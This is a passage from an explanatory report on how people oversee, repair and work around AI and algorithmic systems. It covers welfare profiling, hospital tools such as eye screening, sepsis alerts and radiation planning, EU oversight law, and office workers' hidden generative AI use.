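She corrects 10% of the errors, the product of the four chances (0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5). The agency could still truthfully say that a person with full authority oversees the system. If training doubled her chance of noticing an error, she would correct 20%. Even if she noticed every error in the cases she looked at, she would correct only 25%, because she would still skip half the cases and let through half the errors she found.

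### Why each step fails

Caseload mainly affects whether a person checks the AI's output at all. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about strategies such as concentrating on borderline cases, but an overseer who does that will miss wrong grades that look clear-cut.

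To notice an error, an overseer needs information the system didn't have, or at least a way to tell what the right answer would be. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's records. Someone who sees only the system's summary of a case has much less information to check it against.

Human operators can have authority over an AI system on paper only. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

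An overseer who notices an error and has the authority to correct it may still not do so. Allegheny's staff, for instance, had to justify overriding a mandatory screen-in but not accepting one. Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, because a manager can see an override immediately but may never learn that a recommendation was wrongly accepted. An overseer who isn't told whether her corrections made a difference also has less reason to make another, or to look closely at the next case.

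### Poland's job offices

In May 2014, Poland's job offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person with a computer-based questionnaire. The software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and assigned a profile based on the scores, according to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights. Profile I was for people who were actively looking for work, profile II for those who needed support, and profile III for those furthest from the labor market.

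The profile determined what help a person could get. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) shows that referrals to internships made up 9.9% of the help given to people in profile II, but only 0.8% in profile III. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reported that 33% of the unemployed were in profile III, though Flaszyńska's average for the whole period implies a share of no more than about 20%. Because the unemployed had no right of appeal, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) points out, the clerk was an important safeguard.

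Clerks seldom used their power to change the algorithm's result. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on interviews, documents and statistics to explain why even staff who criticized the algorithm were reluctant to override it. It identifies reasons including ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, the way managers passed the policy on, and working conditions. Some clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it. A clerk could presumably do this by suggesting a different answer to the person she was interviewing, and the records would then show that she agreed with the computer.

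A later study of the same system, *How context matters* (2025), notes that earlier research had mostly blamed people's cognitive limits for their over-reliance on automated decisions. It lists causes in policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Working conditions alone could explain much of the over-reliance. Career counsellors in Polish job offices had an average of 863 clients each in 2014, according to the OECD. Staff also earned bonuses when their office got many people into work, which Flaszyńska says drew their attention to clients who were easy to place. They had little to gain from disputing someone's placement in profile III.

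Clerks also had poor information. Poland's national audit office found that in most of the job offices it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile. The questionnaire eventually circulated online, and some people chose answers that would put them in profile III so that the office would lose interest in them.

But many of the complaints from job offices were about the rules, which an override couldn't change. When the ministry surveyed 327 offices in 2016, 87.8% said the list of help allowed for each profile was inappropriate. If a clerk agreed that a man belonged in profile III but thought he needed an internship, she could get him one only by putting him in a profile she thought was wrong.

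Poland abolished the profiles in June 2019, a year after its Constitutional Tribunal found some of the provisions unconstitutional. The job offices kept the questionnaire as an optional aid, and the formula behind its scales stayed the same, but staff could now offer any kind of help to anyone.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors had to oversee an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for weekly exercises. Each tutor read the logs of at least five anonymized conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum, the tutors would review about 480 conversations in twelve weeks, roughly a fifth of the term's 2,493 interactions. Faas and colleagues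 expect this kind of after-the-fact review to become more common as people oversee more AI agents.

This was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings, and the tutors discussed the task in workshops after six and twelve weeks. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". The conversations were repetitive, the task gave tutors little contact with students, and they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

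The tutors were largely right to doubt their influence. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect students. As a result, the comments changed the assistant only once, in week nine, when the researchers revised its instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

They also added five features to the interface that week. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, which some had already been doing through private channels. They liked getting comments on their own feedback and seeing the assistant change, but wanted both to happen more often. They talked less about a button for saving conversations and a way to message students. Students couldn't reply to the messages, which limited how much they helped tutors build a connection.

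The new interface didn't settle whether the tutors' comments mattered, and all eight still raised the question at the end. It also couldn't establish what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed having objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but their chance of noticing an error isn't well defined until somebody at the university decides how the assistant should behave.

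The evidence for the new features is thin because the tutors used them for only about three weeks. Nearly all the tutors felt more competent at the task by the end, but their ratings of how connected it made them feel mostly stayed the same or fell, even though they praised the sharing page. The study also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many bad answers they caught. Making oversight more enjoyable could even make it less effective, since several tutors valued what they learned from the assistant, and Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

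### Oversight as an excuse for a bad tool

Governments use the promise of human oversight to justify tools that affect people's liberty and income. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies assume, so the policies make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt.

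One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and the court's worries about errors and bias still apply if it does.

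Green's view of human overseers is too pessimistic for some settings. Allegheny's staff coped fairly well with wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the later trial in Larimer County found fewer injuries when teams could see the score. But an agency that doesn't trust a tool to decide alone should still have to show that its staff can catch the tool's mistakes. Green would require it to publish that evidence, along with its reasons for using the tool at all, and to get approval from the public or an elected body first. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need similar approval from the council before they can use surveillance technology.

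Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system.

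The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. Her taking the blame protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. An overseer who has 15 seconds per case is exposed to this blame because her name is on every decision.

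### Ways to make oversight work

An agency could start by changing the job, for example by lowering caseloads, asking staff to give reasons for some agreements as well as for overrides, and telling them what happened after they corrected something. These ideas follow from the field studies, but most still need testing. Green says researchers should evaluate even the familiar requirement to justify overrides in writing.

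An agency can also have the overseer record her own judgment before she sees the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Douglas County's teams worked in roughly this order, and the score rarely changed their minds. The method can therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to dismiss good advice. It also takes time, because the overseer has to do the original task herself. An agency that bought the system to save time might use the method only for a random sample of cases.

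Agencies should also audit the cases in which staff agreed with the system, because the override rate alone doesn't show how many errors staff miss. Suppose staff change 0.5% of outcomes and are always right to do so. They catch every error if the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, but only one in ten if it is wrong in 5%, like the overseer in the table. A second person who rechecked 200 of the accepted cases would find no errors at the lower error rate and could expect to find about nine at the higher one. Such audits work well for benefits calculations. In child welfare, where the right decision is often unclear even afterwards, they would mostly show how often two people disagree.

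Someone also has to be able to act on what an audit finds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs from people who watch for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system or redesign the task. Poland's clerks could change one person's profile, but only the government could change what each profile allowed.

### What EU law requires

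The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to official guidance quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organization can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on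 it. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026 under the Act. The digital omnibus amendments move that date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

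Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no limit on caseloads and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could meet all of the article's design requirements and still sell the system to an office where each counsellor has 863 clients.

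## How hospital staff repair and work around AI systems

An AI system can do well in tests and still be of little use to a hospital until somebody works out who to call about its alerts, or what to tell a patient whose scan it rejects. *Repair work* is the unplanned labor of fitting a new system into an organization's existing jobs, habits and relationships. The Wisconsin caseworkers did a version of this when they had to rescue a foster child's case after an impractical recommendation. Walker (2024), in slides on health policy, describes this labor as necessary but often undervalued and missing from plans. Three hospital studies from the late 2010s, all of systems that did one narrow task, show who ends up doing repair work and what happens when nobody has time for it.

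### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere for review, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's AI system could spot signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

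In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses at 11 clinics used a system that analyzed eye photos. They visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses. To stay accurate, the system rejected photos below a certain quality. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their photos. Patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the photos. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

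A developer can make a system more accurate by having it refuse more difficult images, but each refusal may cost a patient a day's pay and a bus fare. Suppose the system rejects photos from 200 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 200 have the disease. The other 180 make an unnecessary trip, and none of these trips counts as an error if the accuracy figure covers only the photos the system graded.

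The researchers responded by changing the procedure around the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing each rejected photo alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. This was probably safer than leaving the decision to the nurses. Most of them felt able to recognize a diseased eye but couldn't judge the severity of the disease. One nurse told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

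*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the accuracy trial that ran alongside this fieldwork, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. But specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, and a country with 200 specialists can't easily do that for millions of people.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts at Duke

Sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, is treatable but hard to diagnose early. Duke University's hospital built a system called Sepsis Watch for its emergency department. Duke Health says the system checks patients' records every five minutes and analyzes 86 variables. Nurses on a rapid response team receive its alerts and speak to the emergency doctor, who decides whether to start treatment.

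In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins found that the nurses they studied did most of the repair work. PS News (2023) describes the research as a two-year study. An earlier paper from the same project (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation.

The nurses had to raise a possible diagnosis with doctors who outranked them, about patients the nurses hadn't seen. The system showed that a patient was at risk of sepsis, but not why. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a nurse named Dina Sarro says that when doctors asked, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Some doctors didn't consider sepsis a priority for their department and thought the alerts interfered with their judgment, according to a summary by Royer (2020) in *Repairing Innovation*. So the nurses used what they knew about the team's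 schedules and developed ways of delivering the news that would get a response without annoying anyone.

Hospital managers said that the AI system Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from nurses' phone calls to doctors, since the calls reminded doctors about sepsis. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same number of calls in some randomly chosen weeks, using an ordinary checklist instead of the software. If the calls account for most of the improvement, a hospital that buys the software without paying for the nurses' time will see much less benefit.

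### Three radiology departments

Doctors at Duke could ask a nurse about an alert, but radiologists at a large US teaching hospital had only the AI's output. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 of these radiologists in three departments. Over ten months in 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing, documented over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

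The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result. Their opinion differed from that result in most of the cases the researchers observed, and none of the tools showed how it reached its result.

| Diagnosis | What the AI showed | What a radiologist could check it against | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules | Detailed CT scans from many angles, and earlier scans | Investigated, and often revised the diagnosis |
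| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious tissue | Mammograms, earlier images and health records | Took a brief look and dismissed the result |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | One x-ray of the hand and a textbook | Looked at the same x-ray again and kept the first answer |

One lung radiologist found that the AI had marked three spots he hadn't. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the AI result failed to load for a colleague, she messaged and then phoned the technician, and put the case aside while she waited.

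Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, while their tool kept marking harmless calcium deposits. "It's actually just another step for me to do," one said. The bone specialists had more confidence in their own method, which compares the x-ray with textbook pictures at one-year intervals, and didn't know how to interpret a result like "11 years 8 months" from their tool. Published tests had found that this tool agreed with radiologists over 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. The tool and the radiologists could still often disagree about the age itself, because a range of ages counts as normal.

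Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists investigate a disagreement when the tool adds something to their own abilities, when they have time, and when their images are rich enough to investigate with. The departments differed in all three, so the researchers couldn't tell which matters most. They also didn't have patients' long-term outcomes, so they couldn't tell whether the lung radiologists were more accurate, or whether a revised diagnosis was better than the original.

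In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Another experiment, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, found that radiologists who saw a prediction stayed close to it and paid less attention to the patient's clinical history. Some of that shift is sensible, since a more precise reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the value of the history fell about 2.6 times as much as this would justify. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address the underweighting of predictions, but could well make them neglect the history further.

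### A year of AI treatment planning

Unlike those three studies, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, by Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, examines what happens to people's skills after they have used a tool for months. It follows RadPlan, an AI tool for planning radiation treatment, through its first 12 months of routine use at a North American hospital system with five sites. RadPlan drafts a treatment plan, which has to deliver enough radiation to the tumor while sparing healthy organs, and staff review and adjust the draft.

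The study involved 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who design the plans. Many of the doctors saw AI as a threat and the researchers as its representatives, so the team first spent months helping with AI projects to earn their trust. Over the year, the researchers logged RadPlan's use, held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff explained their work as they did it.

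According to the hospital's figures, planning was 15% faster, the plans were slightly better and staff reported more confidence. One administrator called the numbers "gold".

The researchers directly observed some changes behind those figures. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. When the researchers later asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without RadPlan, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

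Most of the evidence that staff lost judgment comes from their own accounts. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting," and that an inner alarm about bad plans now went off less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. A physicist said he doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. Others worried about becoming "button-pushers", though the hospital hadn't downgraded anyone's job during the study.

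These accounts are believable, and they fit what Bainbridge wrote in 1983 about plant operators. But the study had no comparison group, and the test without RadPlan was informal and very small. The interviewers asked directly about signs of fading skill, which may have encouraged people to find some. It is also hard to tell how many people shared each worry, because the paper labels some speakers inconsistently and quotes a 13th and a 14th physicist after listing only 12.

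If RadPlan's first plan is good, making a third alternative may be a waste of time, and several participants thought it reasonable to move faster on routine cases. But staff who make fewer plans may be less able to notice when RadPlan gets an unusual case wrong, or to manage without it during an outage. Senior staff could compare its plans with years of their own experience, but a newcomer who starts with RadPlan may never get that experience. The hospital's performance measures would not have revealed this problem, because they covered only the work people did with the tool.

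### What the staff and researchers designed

In the third month, staff criticized mock-ups of an addition to RadPlan's screen that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why, and the researchers then built it. A doctor could now see, for example, that a colleague had changed the AI's plan because a foreign patient's visa limited the treatment schedule, information RadPlan had no access to. Staff said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to accept its plans automatically. This is encouraging but again self-reported, and a count of quick approvals before and after the change would be better evidence.

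Some staff had already invented their own exercises, such as making at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. In later workshops, participants proposed making such practice official, along with a warning when someone approves a borderline plan instantly and a list of tasks that nobody should automate. The researchers tried out these ideas only on imagined scenarios, with seven new healthcare participants and ten people from software teams, so nobody yet knows whether the ideas preserve skill.

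Regular manual practice may take less time than managers fear. If RadPlan cuts planning time by 15%, a dosimetrist who makes ten plans a week at four hours each saves six hours. Making one of the ten by hand would reduce that saving by 36 minutes, assuming she can still plan by hand as fast as before. An administrator still doubted that anyone could sell the idea of manual practice "when we're 15% faster".

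### Are workarounds a fault to remove?

Managers have good reasons to dislike workarounds. Staff may be wrong about what is safe, newcomers may not know the unofficial method, and the people who could fix the system may never learn about its problems. At the teaching hospital, radiologists in all three departments opened the AI's results, so a log of clicks would have shown the breast cancer tool in constant use even though the doctors mostly dismissed its findings.

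A hospital that bans a workaround loses the protection it provided. One senior oncologist ignored RadPlan's plans for patients with unusual anatomy because the AI didn't account for their circumstances. Another said his team had caught 23 violations of radiation dose limits in a month that the AI had missed. If the hospital had required staff to accept the AI's plans to keep planning fast, it would have removed the check that caught those violations.

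Before banning a workaround, managers should ask what would happen if everyone followed the official procedure exactly. In the Thai clinics, a patient with a healthy eye but a dark photo would have had to travel to another clinic. A workaround can be good evidence of a fault without being the right way to fix it. The nurses retook photos, but the best remedy was the specialist review, which they couldn't have arranged by themselves.

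### Recording them without punishing staff

If staff record their workarounds, other people can look for patterns. The record has to be short, because a nurse with a full waiting room won't write an essay. An invented one from an eye clinic might read:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the system recommend? | Refer the patient, photo unusable |
| What did you do instead? | Moved her to a darker room and took it again |
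| What did you know that the system didn't? | The sun comes straight in until eleven |
| Will it happen again? | Every morning |

One such record is an anecdote, but 40 in a month are a strong case for buying blinds.

If the record gets staff into trouble, they will stop filling it in or, like some of Allegheny County's screeners, go along with the system instead. The records in the RadPlan study had some protection against this because only clinicians could see them, people could hide their names, and the hospital kept the data separate from performance measures. In a workshop, an administrator asked for "veto power without retaliation" for anyone who would be held responsible when the AI fails.

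Hiding names does little to protect a nurse's identity in a clinic with only one, so the hospital needs a written rule against using the records for discipline or performance reviews. The rule should list exceptions, such as concealing an injury. Staff should report immediate dangers at once rather than wait for a monthly count.

If managers can't see the log, it also won't lead them to buy blinds. A clinician the staff trust could report the patterns, without names, to whoever controls the budget or the software, and then tell staff what changed. One oncologist described taking cases where doctors disagreed with the AI to tumor boards, where specialists meet to discuss patients' treatment. That seems a good place for the records too, because the meetings already exist, and one physicist said the proposed routines would fail unless they were part of existing workflows.

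The records staff keep of the AI's mistakes will also be biased. RadPlan's users showed theirs to management when it questioned staffing levels, and the researchers say this helped prevent a cut. One dosimetrist spoke of "building a case file for my own necessity". Staff who fear for their jobs have much more reason to record the AI's mistakes than their own, so the hospital would still need random audits.

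Some participants wanted the AI to learn from their overrides automatically. It could then learn their errors as well as their expertise. Lebovitz and colleagues also note that the approved tools they studied couldn't keep learning in use. To update a tool, its vendor had to seek approval for a new version. Until a new version arrives, staff have to keep using workarounds such as moving patients out of the sun.

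## How office workers use generative AI

Hospitals usually choose an AI system and tell their staff what it is for, but many office workers started using generative AI on their own, and their employers wrote rules later or not at all. Suppose Dana, an account manager at a marketing agency, has ChatGPT draft a proposal for a client. She has to judge whether the agency would allow it and decide how much to tell the model, how carefully to check the draft, and whether to mention ChatGPT to Marcus, the colleague who will add the prices.

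### Permission

Many people in Dana's position break a rule or don't know whether there is one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Free public tools were more common than tools the employer provided. Only 37% of the organizations in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches had a policy for managing AI or detecting unapproved use.

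Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Employers have good reasons for such caution, but a ban can also lead employees to use the tools where their employer can't see. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants kept AI off their work computers and used it on a personal laptop. One described the choice as using AI in secret or working more slowly without it. Any company information they typed into those laptops was harder for the employer to control than it would have been in an approved tool.

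Some workers also keep quiet about using AI when nobody has banned it. A cybersecurity engineer told Xia and colleagues that she wouldn't want to admit to using AI every day while her employer's AI policies were still in draft. She used AI for tasks such as drafting policy reports.

### What the model isn't told

The model can use only the information it has. That may include the agency's old proposals but not the phone call in which the client's new finance director complained about hidden fees.

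Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, interviewed 15 professionals, including a physician, an accountant and an animator, about this kind of problem. All 15 also showed the researchers how they used the tools. Developers have tried to supply the missing context by collecting more data, such as an organization's documents, a user's earlier chats, and the time and location. Moss and colleagues argue that this data is a poor substitute for what professionals mean by context, which includes their clients, projects and working relationships. Separate contexts can also get mixed up or degrade over time. For instance, a model that has stored Dana's instructions for a jokey sports brand might use the same tone for a funeral director.

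Models that accept longer inputs, or start with questions for Dana, should reduce the problem but won't remove it, because she may not realize the finance director's complaint matters, or may not want to type a client's private remarks into a chatbot. The interviews also provide little evidence of how often missing context makes people give up on AI, even though the paper's subtitle includes "barriers to adoption". Moss and colleagues chose frequent users from 235 respondents, so they missed anyone the barriers had stopped.

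*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* draws on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, conducted between July and October 2023. The workers' AI tools lacked information about local institutions, had trouble with local languages and accents, and produced unconvincing images of African people and places. Workers fixed the output by adding constraints to their prompts or supplying local sources. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Workers still have to find the remaining ones, which may be harder when the rest of the draft is good.

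### Checking the draft

The Kenyan and Nigerian workers usually found it harder to make a draft safe to send to a client than to write it. The researchers call this "release work", and it included finding real sources when the AI's references failed and deciding what not to delegate to AI. In a small business, the person who used the tool often also had to answer to the client, which gave them a strong reason to check its output.

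Responsibility is less clear in a larger organization. Dana may assume that Marcus will read the whole proposal when he adds the prices, while he may assume that she checked it before sending it. Some of the workers Xia and colleagues interviewed relied on other people to check the AI's work. An accountant confirmed the AI's answers with senior colleagues, and a human resources officer went over her AI-assisted work with a supervisor who wasn't keen on AI. This is sensible, but it also takes up the supervisor's time.

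If the client asks Marcus why the proposal promises a campaign in six weeks, he will have to defend a sentence that neither he nor Dana wrote. The bankers in *From Tool to Agent* had a harder problem because they had to explain loan decisions made by an automated system. The researchers call this "accountability-authority asymmetry": workers remain accountable for a decision after the authority to make it has shifted to the AI. Marcus still has the authority to change the sentence if he notices it before the proposal goes out.

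Editing can also make a draft look more reliable than it is. Xia and colleagues found that people removed signs of AI to improve the work, to avoid being judged for using AI, or both. A lecturer used guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays to take words like "delves" and "underscores" out of his own writing. That may well improve the writing, but it doesn't correct factual errors, and it removes a clue that might have prompted a reader to check for them.

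### Why people keep quiet

People were hiding their use of language models well before most employers had rules about it. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users said they had hidden their use at some point. The researchers sorted their explanations into eight common reasons.

Some office workers hide their use of AI because they fear disapproval. A trainee solicitor told Xia and colleagues that older lawyers looked down on generative AI and would ask why she didn't use books, so it was "best not to agitate them". Research cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such fears are realistic, because people who disclose AI use can lose others' trust and appear less competent.

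Workers can also benefit from hiding their AI use. A social media manager in Xia's study used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he thought her impression gave him an advantage. Others took pride in editing AI drafts so well that nobody could tell they had used it. They saw a draft that still sounded like ChatGPT as a sign of poor professional skill.

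Some workers don't mention using AI because they think nobody would care. A data analyst's colleagues "just want the answer", and a software engineer thought that discussing his use of AI would be like consulting a colleague about every key press. Freelancers often take a similar view. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 freelancers (39%) said they disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and three (7%) said they wouldn't disclose it at all. A survey that treats all nondisclosure as concealment would therefore overstate how many people are hiding their AI use.

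When workers hide their use of AI, whatever the reason, their colleagues lose a chance to learn from it. One software engineer found out at a weekly meeting that Copilot could write unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and said it hadn't occurred to him to try. He might not have found out for months in an office where everyone pretended to work without AI. Managers contribute to this problem too. A junior data analyst was surprised to learn that his boss used AI, because he had assumed that the boss wrote his reports without it.

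Some workers have a reason to be open about which parts of their work AI did. For *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026) interviewed 21 people in India, with an average age of 57, who were in or moving into jobs between their main career and full retirement. Those already in such jobs deliberately distinguished their own contributions from AI's and promoted their own. That makes sense for someone whose main advantage over younger workers is experience. A 25-year-old who wants to look quick and capable may benefit more from leaving that distinction unclear.

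Employers who ask people to say whether they used AI are asking them to accept a penalty. It might work better to ask what they have checked. Dana could write "dates confirmed with the studio, market figures not checked" at the top of the proposal, which would be more useful to Marcus than "made with ChatGPT" and less embarrassing for her. She could put the same note on a draft she had typed herself. None of these studies tested such a note.

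### The colleague who receives it

If Dana skips the checking, Marcus may have to do it, and he will probably take longer because he doesn't know what she asked the AI for or which parts she changed. Some researchers call AI-generated material that the sender hasn't adapted for the recipient "workslop". Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received some, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Averaged over all desk workers, that is about 1.3 hours a month (0.38 × 3.4). The burden is uneven, and an editor who reviews ten colleagues' drafts could lose far more time than any of them.

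The survey depends on recipients recognizing workslop and estimating the time correctly. They may blame AI for a person's bad writing, and they will miss well-disguised generated text.

Choudhuri and colleagues studied what workers think they owe each other when they share AI-supported work. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 others, of whom 732 rated the qualities of a good human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. Respondents disagreed about whether an AI should take the initiative or own the outcome of its work. From the interviews and survey, the researchers built a taxonomy of "AI work etiquette", which covers obligations in preparing, sharing and taking responsibility for the work. They conclude that designers should pay as much attention to the people who receive AI-supported work as to those who produce it.

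Six of the nine researchers worked for Microsoft, so the company was studying its own employees' opinions of a kind of product it sells. Although the researchers removed identifying details, employees may have been reluctant to tell their employer that the tools were useless or that they passed unchecked drafts to colleagues. This bias would probably favor the tools, so the emphasis on recipients is more believable than praise for Copilot would have been. Microsoft's employees also use AI much more routinely than most office workers, so etiquette that suits them may not suit a law firm where a trainee still hides her AI use.

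### Eight months at a technology company

The best account of what people do with the time AI saves comes from Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley. From April to December 2025, they studied a US technology company with about 200 employees, which provided AI tools but didn't require staff to use them. Ye regularly watched people work on site, attended meetings and joined in everyday conversations. She also conducted more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. She asked them to describe their work, what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, and how they felt at the end of the day. In an interview for Berkeley's business school, Ye said the researchers had started without a hypothesis about whether AI reduced work.

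They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026 that AI had intensified it instead, in three ways.

People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. Product designers, for example, began writing code, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026). As a result, others ended up coaching colleagues or correcting their AI-written code. Employees also took on work that might otherwise have justified hiring someone, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish*.

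Work also spread into breaks. AI made tasks so easy to start that people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to them, which left fewer natural stopping points in the day.

Third, people kept more tasks going at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' description of employees who wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, ran several AI agents in parallel, or revived tasks they had long put off. They felt they had a "partner", but had to keep switching their attention and checking the AI's output.

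Employees often enjoyed individual bursts of prompting and described a sense of momentum, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. One told the researchers that "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*.

Ye and Ranganathan propose that a cycle can develop in which AI enables people to produce more, others come to expect the higher output, and that expectation pushes people to take on still more. Suppose a designer completes ten tasks a week at four hours each, and AI cuts each task to three hours. She could finish in 30 hours, but if she volunteers for four extra tasks, she works 42. Once her manager gets used to 14 tasks, she will seem to have slowed down if she returns to a 40-hour week, even though she would still complete about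 13 tasks, three more than before AI.

In this example, the company gets 40% more output for 5% more hours, which many managers would welcome. Ye responds that the gain may not last, because constant switching and too little rest can impair judgment and lead to mistakes. That is plausible, but eight months is too short to show much about the long run, and the published reports include no count of errors.

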